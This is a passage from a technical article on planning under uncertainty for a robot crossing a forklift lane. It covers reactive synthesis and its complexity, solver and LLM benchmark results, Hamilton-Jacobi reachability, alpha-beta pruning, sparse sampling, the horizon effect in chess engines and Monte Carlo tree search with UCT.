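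Control engineers developed a related theory, Ramadge and Wonham's supervisory control. *LTLf Synthesis on First-Order Agent Programs in Nondeterministic Environments* (Hofmann and Claßen, 2024) describes it as letting the environment make any number of moves before the controller responds. The paper uses the same rule for a robot that serves coffee, since customers may order at any time.

### The cost of an exact answer

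A planner that rescans the whole list may need almost as many passes as there are states, so its running time is polynomial in the size of the game. A faster planner counts the safe actions left in each state and, after a deletion, revisits only the states that can lead to the deleted one. It handles each transition once, so its running time is linear.

The list of states can become too long to work with, because a state usually combines several variables and each new variable multiplies the number of states. If $n$ forklifts run in separate, side-by-side lanes and the robot crosses all the lanes in one move, the crossing has $3 \times 5^n$ states. That is 15 for one forklift, about 29 million for ten and 2.9 × 10<sup>14</sup> for twenty.

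One remedy is to represent a set of states by a formula instead of listing its members, as Asarin, Maler and Pnueli do in *Symbolic Controller Synthesis for Discrete and Timed Systems*. For example, the formula "the robot is in the lane and some forklift is at 0" covers every collision, however many forklifts there are. The solver computes predecessors by manipulating these formulas. This can save a great deal of computation, but some sets have no short formula.

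Complicated goals require extra computation. Designers often write them in linear temporal logic (LTL), which extends ordinary logic with terms such as "always", "eventually", "next" and "until". A single formula can require the robot to avoid collisions and to visit the charger after every delivery. To keep track of which obligations are still open, a solver translates the formula into an automaton, a machine whose states record what remains to be done, and plays the game on that automaton.

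*A Compositional Framework for On-the-Fly LTLf Synthesis* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) studies LTLf, the version of linear temporal logic for runs that end. Solving the game takes time linear in the size of the automaton, but the automaton can be doubly exponential in the size of the formula. *On-the-fly LTLf Synthesis under Partial Observability* (Alon, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) gives a bound on the order of $2^{2^n}$ states for a formula with $n$ subformulas. This is about 4.3 billion for $n = 5$ and 1.8 × 10<sup>19</sup> for $n = 6$.

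Pnueli and Rosner showed in 1989 that LTL synthesis is 2-EXPTIME-complete, so any algorithm for it needs doubly exponential time on some formulas.

In their 2023 paper on best-effort solutions, De Giacomo and colleagues pointed out that in planning, the goal is usually short and the description of the environment long. If the designer writes both as formulas, each can cause a doubly exponential blow-up. De Giacomo and colleagues instead take the environment as a ready-made game, whose size is only exponential in its number of variables, and translate only the goal.

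### What current solvers achieve

Worst cases are a poor guide to how hard it is to solve the specifications people write. Modern solvers also work "on the fly", building the automaton piece by piece and stopping once the part they have built is enough to determine who wins the game.

In *SemML 2.0*, Křetínský, Meggendorfer and Prokop (2026) use machine learning to guess which part of the game to build next. A bad guess slows the tool down but can't produce a wrong answer, because an exact solver still has to find a winning strategy in what has been built. They tested the tool on 1,585 problems from SYNTCOMP 2025, the annual synthesis competition, with a limit of 30 minutes each. It decided whether a controller exists in 1,412 cases and completed the circuit-building task in 1,375. The best rival tool, Strix, managed 1,346 and 1,330.

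Every tool solved 924 of these problems in under ten seconds, and another 128 were too hard for any of them. Neither group shows a difference between the tools in how many problems they can solve, so a lead of 45 circuit problems over Strix is larger than it looks.

Cosy, Li and colleagues' solver, splits a goal of the form "A and B and C" into its parts, computes the winning states for each part and combines the results. If any part is impossible on its own, so is the whole. Cosy solved 3,149 of 3,380 LTLf problems, while the next best tool solved 3,000. Half of the problems could be split, and Cosy solved 1,590 of those, including 1,031 where it only had to find one impossible part. The method is thus especially good at showing that a goal is impossible, which is useful but different from producing a controller.

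Alon and colleagues deal with an agent that can't see every variable. It has to plan for all the states that fit its observations, so the solver works with sets of possible states. On competition problems in which they hid half of the environment's variables, their tool was between 4.81 and 7,892.82 times faster than the best earlier one, depending on the family of problems. Solving the game during construction contributed a factor of 1.17 to 16.54 across all their tests. They attribute most of the improvement to building the automaton compactly, with decision diagrams that store shared parts of the transition table only once. *Fast Obligation Translation and Synthesis* (2026) likewise solves the game directly on such diagrams for one class of LTL formulas.

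Large language models now compete with these tools. *Natural Synthesis* (2026) has a language model write a controller in Verilog, a hardware description language. A model checker, a program that tests every possible run, then either proves the controller correct or returns a run that breaks the specification. The language model can attempt up to two repairs. If its answer is that no controller exists, it writes a winning strategy for the environment, and the checker verifies that instead.

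| Method | SYNTCOMP 2025 problems solved |
|---|---|
| ltlsynt, the competition winner | 1,297 of 1,586 |
| SemML 2.0, building circuits | 1,375 of 1,585 |
| GPT-5.5, first attempt | 1,392 of 1,586 |
| GPT-5.5, after up to two repairs | 1,467 of 1,586 |

These figures come from different hardware and time limits, so small gaps between them mean little. *Natural Synthesis* reports a lead of 170 over the competition winner, but the lead over SemML 2.0 is about half that.

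*Can LLMs Perform Synthesis?* (Egolf, Zhou and Tripakis, 2026) had reached a less favourable conclusion two months earlier. On 433 problems known to have a solution, ltlsynt produced 396 controllers and GPT-5 at most 229. GPT-5 had one attempt, a medium reasoning setting and no feedback. *Natural Synthesis*, which also tested a newer model, attributes the difference to its feedback, its larger reasoning budget, the use of Verilog and the inclusion of impossible specifications. Feedback can't be the main reason, since GPT-5.5 solved 1,392 problems without any. Reasoning mattered far more, since the same model solved only 123 with it switched off.

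A controller that passes the checker is as trustworthy as one from an exact solver. But a shield needs every permitted action in every state, which the safe set provides and a single controller doesn't. If an exact solver finishes without finding a controller, then none exists, but a failed attempt to produce one that passes the checker doesn't prove that. The check can also be too slow, and in the experiments by Egolf and colleagues it ran out of time on 41 of GPT-5's answers.

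### Checkers and Othello

With enough computing time, exact methods can solve a game as large as checkers, which has about 5 × 10<sup>20</sup> positions. In 2007, after 18 years of work on the problem, Jonathan Schaeffer's team announced that perfect play by both sides leads to a draw. They worked backwards to find the result of all 39 trillion positions with ten or fewer pieces, then searched forwards from the opening until the lines of play reached those positions. The forward search took about 10<sup>14</sup> calculations.

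Othello has about 10<sup>28</sup> positions. In 2023, Hiroki Takizawa announced a proof that it is also a draw, using forward search through a small fraction of those positions.

Both proofs are possible because finding the result from the opening position is a narrower problem than computing the safe set. The proofs can leave out any position that good play avoids. No one has a table of the right move in every position of checkers or Othello.

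### Continuous motion

A real robot's position and speed vary continuously. Hamilton-Jacobi reachability applies the deletion method to such systems. In this game, the agent chooses the control $u$, and the environment sets the disturbance $d$, which stands for wind, slippery floors or other traffic. The state $x$ changes at the rate $g(x,u,d)$.

Instead of marking states as safe or unsafe, the method measures the margin. Let $\ell(x)$ be the distance from state $x$ to the nearest failure, with a negative sign inside the failure region. The value $V(x,t)$ is the smallest margin between time $t$ and the end of the horizon, $t_{\text{end}}$, if the control tries to keep it large and the disturbance tries to make it small. In discrete rounds, the calculation would be

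$$V_{k+1}(s) = \min\big\{\, \ell(s),\; \max_a \min_e V_k(f(s,a,e)) \,\big\}, \qquad V_0 = \ell.$$

The states with $V_k \geq 0$ are exactly the set $S_k$ from before. As the length of a round shrinks to zero, this becomes a differential equation:

$$\min\Big\{\, \ell(x) - V(x,t),\; \frac{\partial V}{\partial t} + \max_u \min_d \nabla V \cdot g(x,u,d) \,\Big\} = 0, \qquad V(x,t_{\text{end}}) = \ell(x).$$

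Simple cases don't require solving the game. If the lane is $w$ metres wide, the robot crosses at speed $v$ and the forklift's top speed is $c$, the robot can safely enter when the forklift is more than $cw/v$ metres away. For a 3-metre lane, a robot moving at 1 metre per second and a forklift with a top speed of 2 metres per second, the limit is 6 metres. This is the same rule as $d > 2n$, with metres in place of cells.

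When the model includes acceleration, braking and steering, there is usually no such formula, and a computer has to solve the equation on a grid. With 100 points per variable, three variables need a million grid points and six need 10<sup>12</sup>, which is about the practical limit for the standard method. A robot arm with seven joints has fourteen variables, a position and a speed for each joint. Its grid would have 10<sup>28</sup> points, about as many as Othello has positions.

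## Building a lookahead tree and counting its cost

A grid of 10<sup>28</sup> points is too large to use, but a robot arm needs only one action for its current state, not an answer for every position and speed it might ever have. A lookahead planner therefore starts from the current state and works forwards, considering only states the arm can reach within the next few rounds.

### From the present state to a decision

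The planner expands the tree to a fixed horizon. Most runs will not have ended by then, so it uses an evaluation function to estimate the value of each leaf. It backs these values up towards the root, taking the maximum where the agent moves and the minimum (in minimax) or the weighted average (in expectimax) where the environment moves. The agent carries out the best first action and plans again.

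We can build a simple evaluation function for the crossing by assuming that nothing will get in the robot's way. A state on the near side is then worth 8, a state in the lane is worth 9, and a finished run is worth 0. At (near, 0), a horizon of one round is now enough for the planner to choose waiting, because advancing gives −1 and waiting gives −1 + 8 = 7. Without an evaluation function, a planner with a two-round horizon drove into the forklift from this state.

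At (near, 2), with the forklift moving 0, 1 or 2 cells with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the one-round expectimax planner compares

$$\text{advance: } 0.9 \times (-1 + 9) + 0.1 \times (-1) = 7.1, \qquad \text{wait: } -1 + 8 = 7.$$

It chooses advancing over waiting by a narrow margin, and advancing is also the better choice under the exact calculation. The exact value of waiting one round and then acting as well as possible is 5.31. The evaluation function overrates waiting because it ignores the time the forklift will take to clear the crossing. With a two-round horizon, the estimate for waiting falls to 6.06 because calculation replaces some of the guesswork.

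A tree can also test an invariant goal without an evaluation function. The planner checks whether the robot can avoid a collision for $k$ rounds whatever the forklift does, which is equivalent to checking whether the present state belongs to the set $S_k$ from the exact method. This test does not cover round $k + 1$, so a robot that replans every round can pass it each time and still end up in a state with no safe action left. To prevent that, the planner has to check that the leaves also lie in the safe set.

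### Counting the nodes

If the agent has $a$ actions and the environment has $m$ replies to each, a tree of $h$ rounds has $(am)^h$ leaves. Minimax and expectimax trees have the same shape and differ only in how they combine values. In a game with both an opponent and dice, such as backgammon, each roll also multiplies the number of leaves by the number of possible outcomes.

The robot has two actions and the forklift three replies, so there are six continuations per round and up to 6<sup>10</sup> = 60,466,176 paths over ten rounds. The actual tree from (near, 3) has only 6,966 leaves, because collisions and arrivals end the run and the forklift has no more choices once it reaches the crossing. The number of paths would be much closer to the upper limit if the robot shuttled back and forth across a lane with a steady stream of forklifts.

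Even then, all those paths would run through the same fifteen combinations of positions, so a planner can merge repeated states. The first time it computes a state's value, it stores the result with the number of rounds left, then reuses it whenever another path reaches the same state with the same number of rounds left. Over ten rounds, that makes at most 150 entries with six continuations each, or 900 steps instead of 60 million. The work grows in proportion to the horizon instead of exponentially.

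Chess programmers call this store a transposition table, because different orders of the same moves often transpose into one position. The table works only if the state includes everything that affects future options and outcomes. If the forklift can't stand still more than twice in a row, two paths that both arrive at (near, 2) may leave it with different options, and a planner that merged them would get wrong values.

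Merging removes the explosion when there are far fewer distinct states than paths. With ten forklifts in side-by-side lanes, each action has up to 3<sup>10</sup> = 59,049 replies, and there are about 29 million states. If all ten forklifts start at 3 and the robot waits, merging saves nothing in the first round, because every reply leads to a different state. In the second round, it reduces about 3.5 billion pairs of replies to about a million states. But those states have about 9,500 replies each on average, so the third round still takes about 10 billion steps for each of the robot's two actions.

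These forklifts move independently, so the robot can check each lane separately and set off when every forklift is at 3 or gone. A general-purpose planner can't use this fact unless a designer builds it in.

Chess has the same problem on a larger scale. Shannon estimated that there are about 1,000 possibilities for each pair of moves, one by White and one by Black, and 40 such pairs in a typical game, which gives 10<sup>120</sup> lines of play. A computer that examined 500 million lines a second would need about 6 × 10<sup>103</sup> years to examine them all.

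### Alpha-beta pruning

A minimax planner can use alpha-beta pruning to skip much of the tree without changing its decision. The method, which several people invented independently in the 1950s and 1960s, tracks two numbers during the search. Alpha is the highest total the agent can already guarantee, and beta is the lowest total the environment can already hold it to. When alpha reaches or passes beta at a node, the node's unexplored branches can't affect the choice at the root, so the planner skips them.

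Take the robot at (near, 2) with a two-round horizon and the same evaluation function. All totals below count from the root.

1. The planner tries "wait" first and supposes that the forklift stands still, which leads back to (near, 2) with one round left. If the robot waits again, it is on the near side whatever the forklift does, for a total of −2 + 8 = 6.
2. Still in that second round, the planner tries "advance" and looks first at the two-cell reply. This is a collision, with a total of −2. "Advance" can't be worth more than that here, so the planner skips the other two replies. A forklift that stands still in the first round therefore holds the robot to 6, which becomes beta.
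3. The forklift's other replies to the first "wait" lead to (near, 1) and (near, 0). In both states, waiting again gives 6. The environment gains nothing by choosing either of them, so the planner skips "advance" in both.
4. The first "wait" is therefore worth 6, which becomes alpha at the root. The planner now tries "advance" as the first action and again starts with the two-cell reply, a collision with a total of −1. That is below 6, so it skips everything else.

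The planner examined 9 of the 23 leaves and reached the same decision as a full search. For the rejected action, advancing, it established only an upper bound of −1 on the value. This bound is enough to choose the best action, but not to build a shield.

How much a planner can skip depends on the order of its search. The planner above tried the better action first and looked at the most damaging reply first. If it had started with "advance", it would have had no alpha to compare with and would have skipped less.

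For a tree with $b$ moves at every node and a depth of $d$ plies, where a ply is one move by one side, perfect ordering leaves

$$b^{\lceil d/2 \rceil} + b^{\lfloor d/2 \rfloor} - 1$$

leaves to examine. The Chessprogramming wiki credits this count to Michael Levin in 1961, and the standard analysis is by Knuth and Moore (1975), in *An analysis of alpha-beta pruning*. With $b = 30$ and $d = 6$, the formula gives 53,999 leaves instead of 729 million.

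The formula has two large terms because the planner must prove two things. To show that the agent can get at least $v$, it must examine one action at each of the agent's nodes and every reply to that action, which takes $b^{\lfloor d/2 \rfloor}$ leaves. These actions and replies form a subtree of the same shape as the one Sifakis asks planners to find. To show that the agent can't get more than $v$, the planner must examine every action but only one damaging reply to each, which takes $b^{\lceil d/2 \rceil}$ leaves. The two sets share one leaf, at the end of the line that both sides would choose.

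In the worst case, alpha-beta skips nothing. Simulations in the 1970s suggested that each extra ply multiplies the work by about $b^{0.72}$ when moves are searched in random order. For $b = 30$ moves per position, that factor is about 12, compared with 5.5 under perfect ordering. Good game programs have searched trees within 50% of the smallest possible size.

They do this partly by iterative deepening, which means searching repeatedly, first to a depth of one ply, then two, then three, and using each search to order the moves for the next. The shallow searches add little computation because most of a tree's nodes are in its last layers, and the planner always has a move ready if time runs out. *Variable Depth Search*, a survey of game-tree methods, also describes ordering moves by examining forcing moves first, since these tend to produce early cut-offs among the remaining moves.

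Even perfect ordering only halves the exponent, reducing Shannon's 10<sup>120</sup> lines to about 10<sup>60</sup>. The same computer would still need more than 10<sup>43</sup> years to examine them.

Pruning is also weaker in expectimax, because one terrible reply only lowers a move's average, whereas in minimax it can be enough to rule the move out. To skip the remaining replies, the planner needs a limit on how good they could be. No total from (near, 2) can exceed 8, so once the two-cell reply turns out to be a collision, advancing is worth at most 0.9 × 8 − 0.1 = 7.1. That is still above the 7 that waiting scores on the one-round estimate, so the planner has to keep checking replies. If the two-cell move had probability 0.2 instead of 0.1, the limit would be 6.2 and the planner could stop. Bruce Ballard worked out this kind of pruning for trees with chance nodes in 1983.

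### Sampling the replies

With ten forklifts, each action still has 59,049 possible replies from the environment. When the outcomes are random, a planner can examine only a sample of them. Kearns, Mansour and Ng proved that a sample can be enough for near-optimal planning, however many states there are (*A Sparse Sampling Algorithm for Near-Optimal Planning in Large Markov Decision Processes*, 2001).

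Their planner needs only a simulator that takes a state and an action and returns a reward and a random next state. For each of the $k$ actions at the root, it calls the simulator $C$ times. It does the same from every state that comes back, down to a depth of $H$ rounds. Leaves count as zero. The estimated value of a state is

$$\hat V_h(s) = \max_a \Big\{ R(s,a) + \gamma\, \frac{1}{C} \sum_{i=1}^{C} \hat V_{h-1}(s'_i) \Big\},$$

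where $s'_1, \dots, s'_C$ are the sampled next states and γ is a discount factor below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The agent takes the action with the best estimate at the root, then samples a new tree from wherever it ends up.

The number of simulator calls is on the order of $(kC)^H$, which does not depend on the number of states or replies. With 20 samples per action, the ten-forklift problem has 40 continuations per round instead of 118,098. Over three rounds, the sampled tree has 64,000 leaves, compared with up to 1.6 × 10<sup>15</sup> in the full tree.

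The method works because expectimax uses only the average value over the possible replies. Twenty samples can give a fair estimate of that average, even though they include at most twenty of the 59,049 possible replies. The guarantee doesn't cover invariant goals, because a rare reply that leads to a collision may never turn up in the sample.

The cost still grows exponentially with the horizon. Ten rounds with 20 samples per action would need about 10<sup>16</sup> leaves, and the constants in the proof require a far larger tree. With two actions, rewards of at most 1 per round and a discount factor of 0.9, no policy can be worth more than 10. To guarantee a result within 1 of the best possible, the theorem requires a depth of 79 and about 55 billion samples per action at every node. That tree has roughly 10<sup>872</sup> nodes, far more than Shannon's figure for chess. Nobody would run the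 algorithm with those settings, but the theorem shows that the cost needn't depend on the number of states.

Kearns and colleagues suggest several ways to reduce the computation. Discounting makes errors deep in the tree matter less at the root, so the planner can take fewer samples at deeper levels. One such scheme reduces the running time to its square root. The planner can also merge repeated states at the same level, so that no level has more nodes than there are reachable states. It can also use estimated values at the leaves instead of zeros.

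None of this removes the exponential growth in simulator calls, and it has been proved that nothing can in general. Suppose only one randomly chosen leaf of a binary tree of depth $H$ has a reward. A planner that has only a simulator can't tell which branches to take until it reaches that leaf, so it needs on the order of 2<sup>H</sup> calls. Faster planning requires extra information, such as rewards along the way that hint at where the good leaves are. Monte Carlo tree search uses such information to decide where to sample next, whereas sparse sampling treats every action alike.

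### The horizon effect

A fixed horizon can make a program treat a postponed loss as an avoided one, which chess programmers call the horizon effect. Suppose a chess program's search shows that it will lose a trapped bishop on the last ply, but that it can give away a pawn with check. The opponent has to respond to the check, which uses up two plies and pushes the loss of the bishop past the horizon. The program now counts only the loss of a pawn, so it gives up the pawn. On its next turn the bishop is still trapped, and the program may give up another pawn.

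In the crossing example, the robot can keep postponing a gain. Suppose a cautious minimax planner looks three rounds ahead from (near, 2). The worst case for waiting is that the forklift stands still for all three rounds. The evaluation function then returns 8, as if the lane were clear, so waiting scores −3 + 8 = 5. Advancing scores −1. The robot waits, plans again and gets the same score for waiting. If the forklift has broken down, the robot waits forever.

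Looking further ahead doesn't fix the problem. Each extra round lowers the score for waiting by 1, until at a horizon of ten rounds it reaches −2. Driving out in front of the forklift scores −1, so the planner does that instead. The scoring has no penalty for collisions, but this didn't show at the short horizon because waiting still scored higher.

The usual remedy for losses just past the horizon is to search some lines deeper than others. The Chessprogramming wiki's *Depth* describes the main techniques. Quiescence search follows captures and some checks past the nominal horizon until the position is quiet, so that the program doesn't evaluate a position in the middle of an exchange. Extensions search forcing lines, such as checks, more deeply. Reductions search moves late in the ordering less deeply, because those moves are probably poor.

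A quiet state would be one where the robot is out of the lane. In the two-cell version of the lane, a one-round search found no danger in setting off at (near, 3). With the quiescence rule, the planner can't stop after that round because the robot is in the lane, so it looks one round further and finds the possible collision. It does this extra search only on branches where the robot has set off.

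Selective search can miss a move that matters, though, because forward pruning discards moves that look bad, whereas alpha-beta skips only those that can't affect the result. A planner that applies forward pruning to the environment's moves is no longer guaranteed to consider every reply.

### Where an explicit tree still wins

The best evidence for explicit trees comes from chess. The strongest engine, Stockfish, is built on alpha-beta search. Chessdom's *Stockfish dominates TCEC Superfinal, wins the title for the 18th time* reports that Stockfish scored 57.5 out of 100 against Leela Chess Zero in the 2025 final of the Top Chess Engine Championship. Leela uses a form of Monte Carlo tree search guided by a large neural network.

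The next final, in 2026, was between two alpha-beta engines. Stockfish beat a newcomer called Reckless by 59 to 41, according to Chessdom's *Stockfish claims its 19th TCEC title defeating Reckless in the Superfinal*. In the qualifying league, Stockfish scored 35 points, Reckless 34 and Leela 31. The Stockfish developers have since released version 19, which gained up to 44 Elo rating points over version 18 in their tests.

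Speed explains much of this. Stockfish 18 can search over 500 million positions a second on the fastest hardware, according to its release notes. User-submitted results in OpenBenchmarking's *Stockfish* (2024) average about 390 million a second on 256 processor cores. Stockfish also evaluates positions with a neural network, but the network is small and takes less than a microsecond on an ordinary processor, according to Stockfish's *Frequently Asked Questions*.

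The reported depths are harder to interpret. In a test by Chessify, a company that rents out chess computers, Stockfish reached depth 42 on one processor after searching 1.32 billion positions in 14 minutes (*NPS vs Time to Depth*). With about 35 legal moves per position, perfectly ordered alpha-beta would need around 5 × 10<sup>32</sup> leaves to search 42 plies in full. Stockfish's developers define the effective branching factor as the number $x$ for which $x$ raised to the depth equals the number of positions searched (*Newer and older results showing the average depth for games at fishtest*, 2023). It is 1.65 in this test and would be about 5.9 for perfectly ordered alpha-beta.

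Most of that gap must come from reductions, forward pruning and merged positions, so at "depth 42" Stockfish is far from having checked every line of 42 plies. Stockfish's *General terms* defines depth as a counter of the rounds of iterative deepening, with no simple connection to how far the search goes. The deepest lines usually go well beyond that number.

Greater depth doesn't always mean a better search either. In Chessify's test, the engine took a minute longer to reach the same depth with four processors, because it examined 4.5 billion positions and so covered more alternatives. In the forum discussion *Is Stockfish secret simply search depth?* (Jouni, 2023), Stockfish reached 50 plies in ten minutes on an old desktop processor, while most other engines reached 30 to 40. Another participant replied that any engine can reach a huge depth by pruning enough, so comparing depths between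 engines means little.

Stockfish's developers trained version 18's evaluation network on over 100 billion positions from Leela, which uses Monte Carlo tree search, and used a Leela network to rescore all the training positions for version 19. Because Stockfish now relies on judgements learned from Leela, the championship results don't show that alpha-beta search would have got this far alone.

Chess suits an explicit tree unusually well. The rules are exact and take almost no computation to simulate, each turn offers only a few dozen moves, and a fast evaluation function is available. One strong reply can also overturn a plan that looks good on average, and minimax search is designed to find such replies. A robot with a handful of actions, a short list of things that can go wrong and a fast model is in much the same position, especially if it has to check every reply for only a few rounds.

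A slow model limits how deep the tree can go. If each simulated step takes a millisecond and the robot has a tenth of a second to decide, it can simulate 100 steps. Even with only six continuations per round, that covers two full rounds and less than half of the third.

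## Running Monte Carlo tree search

A planner limited to 100 simulated steps can use Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) to concentrate them on the more promising parts of the tree. MCTS starts with a single node for the present state and simulates possible futures one at a time. Each simulation extends the tree slightly, and its result influences which branch the next one follows, so the tree grows deepest along the branches that look best so far.

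"Monte Carlo" refers to the random sampling. Rémi Coulom named the method in 2006. That same year, Kocsis and Szepesvári's *Bandit based Monte-Carlo Planning* introduced its standard form, UCT (upper confidence bounds applied to trees), as an improvement on the sparse sampling planner of Kearns, Mansour and Ng, which treats every action alike.

### One simulation, step by step

For every state in the tree, the planner stores how often it has tried each action there and the sum of the rewards that followed. Each simulation has four steps:

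1. Selection: starting at the root, the planner picks an action by a scoring rule, gets the next state from the predictive model, and repeats this until it reaches a state that isn't in the tree.
2. Expansion: it adds that state to the tree.
3. Evaluation: it estimates how much reward the agent can still collect from there.
4. Backing up: it goes back along the path. For each action it took, it adds 1 to the count and adds the reward collected from that point on to the sum.

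For an environment that moves at random, the whole program is short:

```
plan(root):
    repeat until the budget runs out:
        simulate(root, 0)
    return the action at the root with the largest n[a]

simulate(s, depth):
    if the run has ended in s: return 0
    if depth = horizon: return evaluate(s)
    if (s, depth) is not in the tree:
        add it, with n[a] = 0 and W[a] = 0 for every action a
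        return evaluate(s)
    if some action a has n[a] = 0: choose it
    otherwise: choose the a with the highest
        scale(W[a] / n[a]) + c * sqrt(ln(N) / n[a])
    next, reward = model(s, a)
    total = reward + simulate(next, depth + 1)
    n[a] = n[a] + 1
    W[a] = W[a] + total
    return total
```

`N` is the sum of the counts `n[a]` in that state, and `scale` converts totals to the range 0–1. With a ten-round horizon and a value of zero at the horizon, the remaining reward in the crossing lies between −10 and 9, so `scale(G)` is (G + 10)/19.

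The original form of `evaluate` is a playout, also called a rollout, in which the planner chooses random actions until the run ends and returns the total. It needs no knowledge of the game beyond the rules, but it can be inaccurate. From (near, 2), with the forklift moving 0, 1 or 2 cells with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, random play averages about 4.9 after advancing and 1.6 after waiting, while the best play gives 7.1 and 5.31. A robot that acts at random may stop in the lane or drive into the forklift, which lowers both averages. As the tree grows, the selection rule replaces more of these random choices with better ones.

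UCT also backs up values differently from the exact calculation. *A Unified Perspective on Value Backup and Exploration in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (2022) writes the value of a state in UCT as the average of its actions' mean values, weighted by how often the search has tried each action. Expectimax would take the highest mean instead. The two results match only once nearly all the visits go to the best action, so the accuracy of the backed-up value depends heavily on the selection rule.

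### The UCT score

At each state, the planner has to divide its simulations between the action that looks best and the actions it has barely tried. Statisticians study the same problem with a row of slot machines, or "one-armed bandits", whose average payouts the player doesn't know. Kocsis and Szepesvári treat every state in the tree as a separate bandit problem and apply an existing rule called UCB1. The planner tries the action with the highest score

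$$\text{mean} + c\sqrt{\frac{\ln N}{n}}.$$

The mean is the action's average result so far, on the 0–1 scale. The second term is a bonus for uncertainty. Here $n$ is the number of times the planner has tried this action, and $N$ is the number of times it has tried any action in this state. Quadrupling $n$ halves the bonus if $N$ stays the same. Since $\ln N$ keeps growing, an action that goes untried for long enough always gets another try. The constant $c$ sets how much the bonus counts.

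Suppose that after 20 simulations from (near, 2), the planner has tried advancing 14 times with a mean of 0.80, and waiting 6 times with a mean of 0.55. With $c = 1.41$, the scores are

$$\text{advance: } 0.80 + 1.41\sqrt{\frac{\ln 20}{14}} \approx 1.45, \qquad \text{wait: } 0.55 + 1.41\sqrt{\frac{\ln 20}{6}} \approx 1.55.$$

The planner tries waiting next, although waiting has the lower mean. If neither mean changed, the planner would try waiting twice in a row before going back to advancing. Waiting would get about 98 of the first 1,000 simulations and about 213 of the first 10,000, so its share would fall from 10% to 2%.

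The value 1.41 is √2, the constant the original UCB1 rule uses for results between 0 and 1. Without the scaling, the gap between the two means would be 4.75 instead of 0.25, and a difference of 0.34 between the bonuses would hardly matter. Programmers usually tune $c$ by experiment. In this example, any value below about 1.02 would have made the planner choose to advance again.

When the budget runs out, the planner has to pick a real action. Kocsis and Szepesvári's program returns the action with the highest mean. Many later programs, including the pseudocode above, return the one with the most visits. An action with a mean of 0.9 after two tries may have been lucky, but one with 900 visits has kept looking good over many tries.

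### Nodes for the environment

The program above calls `model` to draw the environment's reply at random, which is right for an environment that has no goal. *Bootstrapping Monte Carlo Tree Search with an Imperfect Heuristic* (2012) describes the resulting tree as alternating between states and state-action pairs. The planner applies the UCT score only at the states. At a pair, such as (near, 2) with "advance", it samples a reply using the model's probabilities. Over 1,000 visits, the forklift stands still in about 600, moves one cell in about 300 and moves two in about 100, so the plain average of the results approaches the expectimax value without extra calculation.

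An adversary needs a scoring rule of its own. At each state-action pair, the planner picks the reply $e$ with the lowest

$$\text{mean}(e) - c\sqrt{\frac{\ln n}{n_e}},$$

where $n$ is the number of visits to the pair and $n_e$ the number of times the planner has tried that reply. Kocsis and Szepesvári do the same thing by reversing the sign of the values at the opponent's nodes. In a game where values are chances of winning, the program can replace each value $v$ with $1 - v$.

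The value of an adversary's node is still an average, so it approaches the minimum only gradually. Suppose two of the three replies to "advance" always lead to a total of 8, and the third always leads to a collision and a total of −1. With $c = 1.41$ and the scaling above, the average is about 1.4 after 100 visits, −0.3 after 1,000 and −0.9 after 10,000.

A planner that treats an adversary's replies as chance can settle on the wrong move. For example, suppose the forklift always makes the worst move for the robot but can't stand still more than twice in a row. At (near, 2), waiting guarantees the robot a total of 1, while advancing guarantees only −1. If the program draws the forklift's replies with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, advancing has an expected total of 7.1. No policy that starts by waiting can earn more than 7, so the search recommends advancing and the forklift hits the robot.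 Extra simulations only make the estimate of 7.1 more precise. The opposite mistake, treating chance as an adversary, makes the planner prepare for bad luck in every round.

### Does it find the best action?

Kocsis and Szepesvári stated a convergence theorem for Markov decision processes with a fixed horizon. If each round's reward lies between 0 and 1 and the bonus is multiplied by the horizon, the average error in the root's estimated value after $n$ simulations is on the order of $(\ln n)/n$. The probability of choosing the wrong action at the root also falls to zero at a polynomial rate.

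Kocsis and Szepesvári reasoned upwards from the bottom of the tree. A state in the last layer is an ordinary bandit problem, because the average payoff of each action is fixed. One layer up, the average payoffs drift because the choice of actions below is still improving. They argued that these averages still settle quickly enough for the logarithmic bonus to work, and that the same reasoning applies at each layer up to the root.

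They also tested UCT on artificial two-player games, using 200 random trees of each shape. On trees with two moves per position and a depth of 20, and those with eight moves and a depth of 8, UCT needed about as many leaves as alpha-beta to settle on the correct move. The number of leaves grew roughly as $b^{d/2}$, as it does for alpha-beta with good move ordering. UCT could be faster if the user accepted a small chance of error. In these experiments they used a bonus that changed with depth, so the results don't directly test the version in the theorem.

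*Non-Asymptotic Analysis of Monte Carlo Tree Search* (Shah, Xie and Xu, 2019) explains a gap in the proof. The proof assumes that large deviations in a node's accumulated reward become exponentially unlikely. The step meant to establish this requires a kind of independence between simulations, but each simulation depends on the results of earlier ones. Audibert and colleagues had already shown in 2009 that, even in a single bandit problem with fixed payoffs, the probability of large deviations under UCB1 falls only polynomially.

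Shah and colleagues repaired the result by changing the bonus. After $t$ visits to a state and $s$ tries of an action, the old bonus is proportional to $\sqrt{\ln t / s}$ and the new one to $t^{1/4}/s^{1/2}$. After 10,000 visits, the numerators are about 3 and 10, and after a million they are 3.7 and 32, so the corrected version explores considerably more. If the evaluation of the leaves is wrong by at most $\varepsilon_0$, the error at the root is at most

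$$\delta\,\varepsilon_0 + O(n^{-1/2}),$$

where δ is below 1 and depends on the depth of the tree. The second term is the sampling error, and halving it takes four times as many simulations. The first term doesn't depend on the number of simulations, so a planner with a bad evaluation function needs a deeper tree or a better function.

Chang (2024), in *On the Convergence Rate of MCTS for the Optimal Value Estimation*, calls this rate "dispiriting" and points out that the error falls faster, on the order of $(\ln n)/n$, with a simpler method that treats each complete policy as one arm of a single bandit problem. This is an advantage only in the long run, because the planner must first try each policy once. The crossing has 512 policies, and larger problems have far more.

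UCB1 may also be unsuited to planning. It is designed to limit a gambler's losses while learning, but a planner loses nothing by simulating a bad action. Domshlak and Feldman argue in *To UCT, or not to UCT?* that UCT is unlikely to be the best form of MCTS for an agent choosing its next action. In the worst case, UCT can need more samples than choosing actions uniformly at random.

### Learned policies and values

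In Go, the first player has 361 possible moves, and a game can last 300 moves. Plain UCT tries every action once before repeating any, so from an empty board its first 361 simulations would each try a different first move. A random playout to the end of a Go game is also a weak guide to who is winning.

AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, used neural networks for both problems. A policy network takes a position and gives each move a probability of being good. A value network predicts who will win. Eric Jang, a roboticist who has rebuilt AlphaGo with current tools, said in his Dwarkesh Podcast interview that the policy network narrows the tree and the value network makes it shallower.

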